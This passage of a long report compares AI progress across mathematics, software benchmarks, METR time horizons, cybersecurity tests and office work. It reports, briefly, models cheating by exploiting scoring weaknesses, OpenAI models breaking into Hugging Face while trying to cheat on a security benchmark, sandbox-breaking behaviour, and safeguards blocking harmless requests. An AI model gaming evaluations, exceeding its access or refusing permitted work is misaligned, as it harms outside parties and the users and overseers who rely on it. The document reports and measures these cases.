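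Between 2021 and 2023, scores on school problems rose by more than 80 points, so a very large gain fell on questions that children ask every day. Large gains moved to rarer questions after models had mastered the common ones. This order fits the difficulty claim and gives little reason to think that models improve on questions because they are rare. Other fields may not follow the same path, because computers can check answers in mathematics, which makes it unusually easy to train on.

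### How mathematicians experienced the change

People who do ask research-level questions noticed the gains at once. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses in the days after OpenAI's October release. Tim Santens had thought of the quasi-Riemann result as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found that two of the solutions, to very different problems, used a technique from his own papers. The gains also reached mathematicians' daily work. Etingof and Gerovitch write in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that a model can now produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no help.

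Before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, three doctoral students at MIT surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions. They published the results in late October 2026. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that about 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, and only 9% said it had risen. About 77% felt less motivated to do research.

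Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) notes that its respondents chose to take part and do not represent all mathematicians. The most worried may have been more likely to answer. The survey also asked about careers, not the quality of a model's answers, and someone can fear for their job because of what they read in the news.

How the respondents use AI is better evidence that it has become useful to them. Among those who described their use, 85% searched the literature with it, 68% looked for errors and 54% used it to prove particular results. DeepTech reports that more than 60% of those who use AI in their research pay for it themselves, and about 17% of all respondents spend $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. Yet about 55% dislike using AI for research, and DeepTech attributes much of the spending to a fear of falling behind colleagues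 who use it.

Better answers from AI can be unwelcome to these mathematicians. According to Radar Digital, 76.5% of those who answered the question would be unhappy if an AI solved a problem they had been working on. Some have stopped talking about unfinished work because a colleague could give the problem to a model and solve it first.

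## Debugging and longer software tasks

A computer can check much of a programmer's work, as it can a mathematician's, because a program either passes a test or fails it. Few ChatGPT messages are about programming, but researchers have measured AI models' progress at it in unusual detail. Some run benchmarks and others time programmers at work, and the two methods can give very different impressions of the same models.

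### How SWE-bench Verified works

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in software. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each of the 500 problems starts with a fault reported in one of 12 open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The projects' programmers have since fixed these faults, so each problem has a known solution.

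One problem comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Someone reported that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break. The model receives this report and the project's code from before the fix, and it has to find the code responsible and propose a change, called a patch. Django compares each username with a pattern, and the symbol at the end of the pattern allowed a final line break. The programmers who fixed the fault only had to replace that symbol with a stricter one in two places.

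The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. For Django, such a test could submit a username with a line break and check that the site refuses it. The other set already passes on the old code and should still pass, to check that the patch has not broken anything else. The model solves the problem only if every test passes, and it gets no credit for code that is clear or easy to maintain.

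### Flawed tests and leaked answers

Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2026 reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% to nearly 100% in a year. OpenAI reports lower scores, with the best rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. The Index may be comparing models with a human baseline instead of reporting the share of problems solved, which would explain some of the difference.

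To find out why progress had slowed, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. Experts had already chosen the benchmark's 500 problems from a larger set of 1,699 to avoid such flaws.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one way of fixing the bug. For example, the programmers who fixed a bug in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, added a function called `get_annotation`. The tests require a function with that name, which isn't in the bug report, so a model that fixes the bug another way fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered things that were missing from the problem description. One problem's description includes only one bug in a mathematical function, but its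 tests check for three.

A model that failed all 82 flawed problems could score at most about 84%, so a score far above that is suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included, from memory, the fact that Django added this setting in about version 4.1.

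OpenAI then checked whether models from three companies had been trained on the problems. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the username problem and its fix when given only the problem's identification number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and less serious leaks.

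Part of the rise on SWE-bench Verified may therefore come from models remembering the tasks, though exactly how much is unknown. Tests that aren't on the public internet give better evidence of progress.

### Measuring ability by the length of a task

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, runs such a test and keeps many of its tasks private. It reports results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method it used until mid-2026.

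METR first pays skilled people, who average about five years of relevant experience, to do the tasks, which mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average would. METR then runs each model six times on every task and scores the results automatically. Reviewers also check for runs in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a weakness in the scoring.

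Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the length of a task to the model's chance of success. If *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the model's time horizon, the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\beta \log_2 (t/h)}}$$

When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is one half. β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. It averaged about 0.6 in METR's original tests, so doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

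The curve hides much of the variation between tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A time horizon doesn't measure how long a model can work, since models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

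A 50% success rate is a low standard for work that someone depends on. With β at 0.6, a model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks about a fifth as long as its 50% horizon. METR hasn't published a horizon for 99% reliability because measuring it would require many more very short tasks.

By 2026 the test tasks were becoming too short to measure the best models reliably. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks that determined the original results mostly took people eight hours or less, and by May METR warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on a new set that includes much longer tasks. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, whereas the longest horizon in March 2025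 was about an hour. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The formula shows how such a gain would be spread across tasks of different lengths. The table compares horizons of one hour and 27 hours, with β at 0.6 for both.

| Length of task for a person | Success with a 1-hour horizon | Success with a 27-hour horizon | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% | over 99% | 3 |
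| 15 minutes | 77% | 98% | 21 |
| 1 hour | 50% | 95% | 45 |
| 8 hours | 14% | 74% | 60 |
| 40 hours | 4% | 42% | 38 |

The gain in log-odds is about 2.9 in every row, but the gains in percentage points are very different, as they were for the one-step and hundred-step tasks. People who hand over a day's work would find that most attempts now succeed, which fits the difficulty claim.

### How reliable the horizons are

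The length of a time horizon is less certain than its rate of growth. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for errors in the human times. METR had ignored failed human attempts, and some of the times are based on only a few people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if all the human times were too long or too short by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a ten-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. The November results may be particularly uncertain because most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

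Doublings in time horizon may not all be equally large improvements either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling in task length. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. A model that could manage three-minute tasks was therefore already close to managing 30-minute ones, while the next tenfold increase, to five hours, required much more improvement. If this is right, some of the early growth in horizons was easier to achieve than later growth, and a steady doubling time would understate recent progress.

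Task length also predicts difficulty poorly in some other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* found that models answered questions about long videos nearly as well as questions about short ones. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. MIT researchers found a much weaker link between task length and model success in office work than METR found in software.

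### Software compared with other fields

In July 2025 METR compared time horizons across fields using nine existing benchmarks, without running new experiments. For most benchmarks it had only overall scores, so it estimated how long the tasks took people and often assumed the same β (how steeply success falls as tasks get longer) as in its software tests. The results are rough, but they show very large differences between fields.

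| Kind of task | Time horizon in mid-2025 | Rate of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and contest mathematics | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | About the same |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | Doubling about every 20 months |

In 2025, AI agents were much worse at using a computer than at programming, but they were improving about as fast, so their struggles with web forms didn't mean that AI was progressing only in technical fields. If horizons double every four months, a field with horizons 50 times shorter is just under two years behind. The agents sometimes failed for simple reasons. OSWorld, the paper that introduced one of the benchmarks, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

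If the two-year gap has persisted, agents that work through a screen would now be about where software agents were in late 2024, with time horizons of less than an hour. This is a projection from the 2025 trend, and progress could have been much faster, for example if developers fixed the problem with mouse clicks.

Self-driving shows that rates of improvement can also differ. A horizon that doubles every four months becomes 64 times as long in two years, while one that doubles every 20 months, as in self-driving, becomes only 2.3 times as long. METR used a different method for driving, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

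METR's comparison supports a weaker form of the field claim than the horizon lengths alone would suggest, because fields with very different horizons were often improving at similar rates. But the comparison covers few of the things people commonly ask chatbots. None of the benchmarks tests advice or editing, and METR notes that they mostly leave out the skills needed for management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States. METR also suspects that researchers tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon.

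### Work that is harder to check

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up in areas where answers are harder to check.

METR's November update included a few tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's own researchers to use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers found none of the designs useful. But the designs had improved. METR rated the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier models had been clearly below it. The newer designs were still not good enough to be of much use, so someone who only wanted a usable design would have missed the gain. In another task, scoring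 philosophical arguments, models did worse than people.

AI companies see a similar gap in their own programming. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how well agents do the work that its employees give them. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, without human help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on the training of new models but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference, the process of running a trained model to produce answers. Success varied greatly between kinds of task, even though all of this work is specialised and most of it involves code.

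*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time (their "horizon") inside OpenAI and Google with estimates for equally capable models on METR's tests. The estimates were 33 times higher than OpenAI's figure and 41 times higher than Google's. Faisal gives the companies' horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart implied, and argues that such figures discredit those forecasts. If Naam is right, agents doing real work have both shorter horizons than METR's tests suggest and smaller gains than the forecasts implied.

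The size of this gap depends heavily on the 80% standard. If OpenAI's agents complete 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, their horizon at 50% is probably between two and three hours. That is about a tenth of METR's 27 hours, so the gap is roughly a factor of 10 rather than 33. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ.

Some real requests may also be impossible as stated, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of them were, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. Under METR's formula, with β at 0.6, this would make the 80% horizon about five times shorter, even though the agent was no less capable. Impossible requests could therefore explain a good part of the gap, but a rate of 15% would still leave a factor of about seven between METR's tests and OpenAI's work.

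METR has never presented its horizons as a forecast of which jobs AI can do, though people who share the chart often imply that models may soon replace many office workers, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes. METR says that its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while much real work depends on other people and on unwritten knowledge. Its researchers found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own work.

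### Whether AI saves programmers time

Benchmarks measure what a model can finish, but a programmer may care more about how long the work takes. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure how AI affects that time. Sixteen experienced developers brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided, task by task, whether they could use AI, and most developers used tools based on models from early 2025. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had reduced their time by 20%.

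METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI among developers who had also taken part in the earlier trial, and 4% less among new recruits. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. They may also understate the time saved, because between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and these may have been the tasks where AI would have helped most. Their reluctance suggests that they had come to find the tools useful, though the earlier trial shows that developers can be wrong about how much time they save.

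A simple calculation shows how a model can pass many tests without saving time. Suppose a task takes a developer *T* minutes alone. With AI, the developer spends *s* minutes explaining the task and *r* minutes checking the result. The model succeeds with probability *p*, and if it fails the developer does the whole task alone. The average time saved is

$$pT - (s + r)$$

AI saves time on average only if *p*, its chance of success, is greater than (*s* + *r*)/*T*, where *s* is the time spent explaining the task, *r* is the time spent checking the result, and *T* is the time the task takes without AI. If a task takes 60 minutes without AI, and explaining and checking take 25, a model that succeeds half the time saves five minutes on average, while one that succeeds 40% of the time loses a minute.

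The time a model saves also depends on how well the developer knows the code. A newcomer to a project might need two hours for a task that an experienced developer on that project can do in 45 minutes. If explaining the task and checking the result take 25 minutes and the model succeeds half the time, the newcomer saves 35 minutes and the experienced developer loses two and a half minutes. METR's time horizons are based on people new to the code, while its 2025 trial studied people who knew it well. The same model could therefore have a time horizon of an hour and still slow down the developers in the trial.

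A patch can also pass every test and still need more work before anyone can use it. The tests may not cover an important case, or the code may be hard for others to maintain. These problems increase *r* without changing the benchmark score. A better model can leave the developer fewer mistakes to look for, but a score based only on whether the tests pass would not show that gain.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compares two generations of models more directly. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and asked them to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model (trains it further). Each participant had eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the results that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. The study was a pilot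 with a single task, which was easy to score by timing the program. Even so, people would notice a gain that saves them nearly half a working day.

Someone who can't program may benefit differently from better models, because for them *T* is the time it takes to learn programming or the cost of hiring a programmer. Even a model that often fails may therefore be worth trying, although they can't check the code it writes.

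## Cybersecurity

A security flaw is a software fault that an attacker can use, so finding one takes many of the same skills as debugging. Writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, is a separate task. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because the company considered the model too good at both tasks. Mythos is the best-documented case of a sudden gain in one specialised field.

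Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, could rarely write a working exploit without help. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the formal version of this test had 250 attempts and left out some of the browser's normal protections. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which Firefox's developers have since fixed. The result therefore shows that Mythos could exploit those two flaws reliably, but it is weaker evidence of how many different flaws it could exploit. Mythos still did better than the older models when Anthropic removed the two flaws from the test.

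### Exercises and simulated networks

Many security tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Cybench consists of 40 professional-level exercises from four competitions. The best score rose from 15% to 93% by early 2026. Mythos Preview then solved all 35 exercises Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts. Because earlier models had already scored close to the maximum, Cybench couldn't measure how much better Mythos was.

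The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models with its own exercises. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. However, Mythos had only a small lead over other recent models. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* describes Mythos's results on AISI's separate exercises as broadly comparable with those of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6.

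The difference was clearer on The Last Ones, a longer test in which a model has to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Each of the leading models had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps, and Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos was also the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts.

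AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, a simulated network, in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three. The later Mythos was also the first model to finish AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Neither network had active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so the results don't show whether Mythos could break into a well-defended network.

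### Epoch AI's review of the evidence

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos's cyber capabilities, pointing out that GPT-5.5 matched it on several tests and that GPT-5.5's release had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence, looking separately at writing exploits and finding flaws.

Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index for exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). The sceptics had some reason for doubt, because some of the early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos that was about as good as GPT-5.5, and others used nearly saturated benchmarks.

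The evidence on finding flaws is weaker because models had saturated every public benchmark for it. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations that had used Mythos. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations were also searching much harder, helped by up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models. If flaws found grow in proportion to effort, 3.6 times as much searching could have produced the May figure without a better model.

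The programmers who maintain curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw in it and reported four others that turned out not to be real. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more problems, or more advanced ones, than the earlier tools had. This is a demanding test because the earlier tools had already found the easier flaws.

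Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was a large advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget was uncertain. It thought the main improvements in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Carlini and colleagues provide some support for the claim about judgement. Human experts agreed exactly with Mythos's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, but the paper gives no such figure for an older model. False alarms were already rare in some earlier work. All 112 reports that Opus 4.6 sent to Firefox's developers were correct, because an automatic tool can confirm faults of that type.

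### Security compared with other fields

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos for these abilities, and that they came from general improvements in code, reasoning and working independently. Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, suspects instead that they came from reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for successful attempts at security tasks. Anthropic knows how it trained the model, but outsiders can't check its account.

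If the gain were specific to security, the same model should have improved much less elsewhere. The table compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 on eight tests. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) provides the results for ExploitGym, which tests whether models can exploit 898 known flaws in real software. The other results come from the system card.

| Test | What it covers | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
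|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA Mathematical Olympiad 2026 | Mathematical proofs | 42.3% | 97.6% | 55.3 | 4.0 |
| ExploitGym | Security: writing exploits | 1.7% | 17.5% | 15.8 | 2.5 |
| GraphWalks | Tracing links through very long texts | 38.7% | 80.0% | 41.3 | 1.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Fixing software | 53.4% | 77.8% | 24.4 | 1.1 |
| CyberGym | Security: reproducing known flaws | 67% | 83% | 16 | 0.9 |
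| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.3% | 94.5% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| OSWorld | Computer tasks such as editing documents and managing files | 72.7% | 79.6% | 6.9 | 0.4 |
| MMMLU | Academic questions in 14 languages | 91.1% | 92.7% | 1.6 | 0.2 |

Other fields also made large gains. The gain in mathematical proofs was larger than either security gain on both measures, and the gain in fixing software was larger than the gain on CyberGym. The smallest gains were on academic questions, where Opus 4.6 already scored above 90%. OSWorld is closer to ordinary work and left more room to improve, but the score rose by only seven points. The Firefox test would show a larger gain than any in the table, but almost all of the successes came from two flaws.

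Models had been improving at security tasks about as fast as at other software work. In February 2026 AISI estimated that time horizons on security tasks, at an 80% success rate, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The equivalent figure for METR's software tasks was 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the security trend, but AISI couldn't tell by how much because both models completed nearly all of its longest tasks. The two models come from different companies, so the cause is unlikely to be something that only Anthropic did, though both companies may have trained their models on security tasks.

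### How steady progress can look sudden

In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi argues that Mythos fit the trend, given its larger size and the time since earlier models, but that its security skills crossed a threshold and became dangerous. A small improvement at each step can be enough to cross such a threshold, as in the hundred-step task described earlier.

The Last Ones can serve as an example. Suppose that a model completes each of the 32 steps with probability *p*, and that an attempt ends at the first failure. The average number of steps completed is

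$$p + p^2 + \dots + p^{32} = \frac{p\,(1-p^{32})}{1-p}$$

and the chance of completing them all is *p* to the power 32. Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps corresponds to a *p* of 95.3%, and Mythos Preview's average of 22 to 97.6%. The chance of taking over the whole network is then 22% for Opus and 46% for Mythos, so an improvement of about two percentage points per step doubles it.

In the real test, Opus never finished and Mythos finished in three of its ten attempts. Both did worse than this calculation suggests, perhaps because a few difficult steps stopped many attempts. Ten attempts are also too few to measure the rates precisely. But someone who counted only complete takeovers would have seen a new ability appear, while the average number of steps completed rose by a little over a third.

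Some of the jump remains even when tests give partial credit. ExploitBench, another test described by Cheng and colleagues, gives credit for 16 separate abilities involved in exploiting flaws in a browser component. Opus 4.6 had begun to reach the middle levels, but progress from there to the top level was abrupt. Mythos Preview reached the top level on 21 of 41 flaws, while no other model reached it under the same conditions.

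The jump probably came mainly from general progress, because the same model also improved greatly in mathematics, programming and handling long texts. Training aimed at security could have added to it, and the gains in several fields may share a cause, such as training on answers that a computer can check. The OSWorld result shows that the gains were uneven.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI uses a different kind of threshold to decide what safeguards a model needs. A model reaches the company's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach this level. OpenAI had rated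 Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. Because the model might have seen the vulnerabilities in that benchmark during training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent ones, where it did much better than Sol. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown vulnerabilities in a well-protected browser and operating system and wrote working exploits for them.

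The security company Irregular tested Astra and Sol with OpenAI's cooperation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for Sol. Astra's success rate was 63% on challenges labelled easy, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, against 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. Sol's rates were similar across the first three categories, so the labels were a poor guide to how difficult the challenges were for it. On separate tasks about avoiding detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%, so progress was uneven even within security.

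Irregular adds that the abilities it observed did not include successfully attacking fully hardened targets. This fits poorly with OpenAI's announcement, although OpenAI relied partly on its own expert-led tests. The change of rating also exaggerates the difference between the models. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that Sol had already found unknown flaws in widely used software.

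### Why most users can't notice the gain

Few people ask a chatbot to find flaws in a browser, and most of those who do can't use the strongest models for it. Anthropic at first limited Mythos Preview to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. In June 2026 it released two versions of a newer model: Claude Mythos 5 for approved organisations and Claude Fable 5 for the public. Fable 5 passes security requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that fewer than 5% of Fable sessions switch to the older model for any reason.

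For someone who used Opus 4.8 before, the same model still answers a blocked security request, so the gain *g* on that request is zero. These requests would add nothing to the average gain *G* even if they were common.

The restrictions have continued with later models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one underlying model with a public version and a restricted one. OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced security functions to a group of testers. Independent results for some newer models may also be harder to obtain. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time Anthropic had left AISI out.

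Such limits may only delay wider access. AISI found that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's restrictions, trailed the leading closed models in cybersecurity by four to seven months, down from six to ten months previously.

Some users will notice the safeguards more than the gain in capability. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 would sometimes block harmless requests. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks could interrupt legitimate work, including work that seems unrelated to security.

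People do ask ordinary security questions, such as whether an email is a scam. The tests described here mostly measure attacks, so they provide little evidence of how well models answer these questions. Only one benchmark in Epoch AI's index is explicitly about defence, and it covers writing rules to detect intrusions, which is a specialist's task.

### Patches and break-ins

People can benefit from these abilities without using a chatbot. Anthropic (2026) names Apple, Google and Microsoft among its partners in Project Glasswing, and reports that Mythos Preview found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. When a company fixes such a flaw, its customers receive the fix in a software update, and they will probably never know if it prevents an attack.

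When Anthropic announced Mythos, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found, partly because people check the most serious reports before sending them to the developers. By July, Epoch AI saw a large increase in the number of serious flaws that organisations were disclosing and patching. It thought the strongest models had so far mainly helped defenders, probably because access to them was restricted.

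The same abilities can also harm people who never use them. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a security benchmark. The models used at least three previously unknown flaws in the two companies' systems. Epoch AI expects many more attacks this sophisticated if such abilities become widely available or if models act on their own again.

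## Office work judged by people who do it

A computer can check much of the work in mathematics, programming and security, but people have to judge most office work. Two managers may disagree about whether a lesson plan, a budget memo or a reply to a complaint is good enough. A very large set of ratings by people with office jobs shows a clear improvement in the answers they get. They should have seen little change if models had improved only in technical fields, so these ratings are the best evidence against the claim that progress falls mainly on questions few people ask.

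The ratings come from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the economics of computing. They published preliminary results in March 2026 and a much larger version in July. Several numbers differ between the versions, so the figures below are from July unless marked otherwise.

### How workers rated the answers

The researchers started from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks each occupation involves. They had GPT-4 screen 18,786 of these tasks and kept the 63% where it estimated that a language model could save at least a tenth of the time. GPT-5 then turned each task into scenarios of about 150 words, which had to include all the information needed to do the work. Forty-one models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, wrote answers of up to 700 words.

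The raters were Americans recruited online, with at least six months' experience in their occupation. Each chose a task from their own job, confirmed that the scenario was realistic, and rated answers from five models without being told that AI had written them. Their median estimate of how long the task would take a person was two hours and 45 minutes. The July results cover more than 6,000 tasks and 60,000 ratings.

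Raters used a nine-point scale. A score of 1 to 3 means the answer needs substantial or complete rework, and a score of 4 to 6 means it is useful after editing. An answer that needs no edits gets a 7 if it is just sufficient, an 8 if it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 if it is better. Mertens and colleagues count 7 or above as a success, which leaves out some useful gains. An improvement from 4 to 6 saves the reader a good deal of editing, but both scores count as failures.

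Across all models and scenarios, 60% of answers were at least sufficient, 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Frontier models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose steadily, from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

Someone who gave a model ten such tasks a month would have got about one more usable answer by the end of that period. Users could easily overlook a gain this small, especially if they never counted the failures. More than a quarter of the answers still needed editing, so models had plenty of room to improve. Cowen's view that many everyday answers are nearly finished doesn't fit requests like these.

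### Why a flat curve means broad gains

Mertens and colleagues relate success to task length with a logistic curve, as METR does for its time horizons. If *P* is the chance of success and *t* is the length of the task in minutes, then

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a + b\,\log_{10} t$$

The left side is the log-odds of success. The slope *b* is how much the log-odds change when a task becomes ten times as long. For all models together, *b* is −0.27, so a model that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks should succeed on about 53% of ten-hour tasks.

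METR's curves are much steeper. Mertens and colleagues fitted the same equation to METR's data and got a slope of −1.08, which would lower the success rate from 60% to 34%. METR's curves for individual models are steeper still, with an average β of 0.6 per doubling. That is equivalent to a slope of about −2 in this equation, which would lower the success rate from 60% to 17%.

The slope determines which tasks benefit from a better model. On a steep curve, models nearly always succeed at short tasks and nearly always fail at long ones, so an improvement mostly affects the tasks in between. Mertens and colleagues call this a crashing wave, because AI quickly goes from failing at those tasks to succeeding. On a flat curve, short and long tasks all have middling success rates, and an improvement raises them all by similar amounts, a pattern they call a rising tide.

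The first three columns of figures in the table use the July equation for frontier models, which has a slope of −0.31 and adds 0.41 to the log-odds each year. The last column applies the same yearly improvement to a curve with a slope of −2 that also starts at 60% on tasks of an hour and a half.

| Length of task for a person | Success in mid-2024 | Success in late 2025 | Gain in percentage points | Gain on a steep curve |
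|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 65% | 76% | 11 | 5 |
| 1 hour | 61% | 72% | 11 | 10 |
| 4 hours | 57% | 69% | 12 | 13 |
| 40 hours | 49% | 62% | 13 | 5 |

The gains on the flat curve are similar partly because the equation uses the same slope for every date. To test this assumption, Mertens and colleagues also let the slope vary over time and found no significant change.

Time horizons are a poor measure of progress when success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer. A tenfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.31, so an annual gain of 0.41 lets models complete tasks about 22 times as long at the same success rate. That is a doubling every 2.7 months, faster than METR found for software. But the success rate on tasks of any given length rose by only eight to ten percentage points a year. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by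 the success rate. The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate required. By the same equation, the late-2025 models have a horizon of about two and a half hours at 70% success, but only about five minutes at 80%.

### Why the curve might be flat

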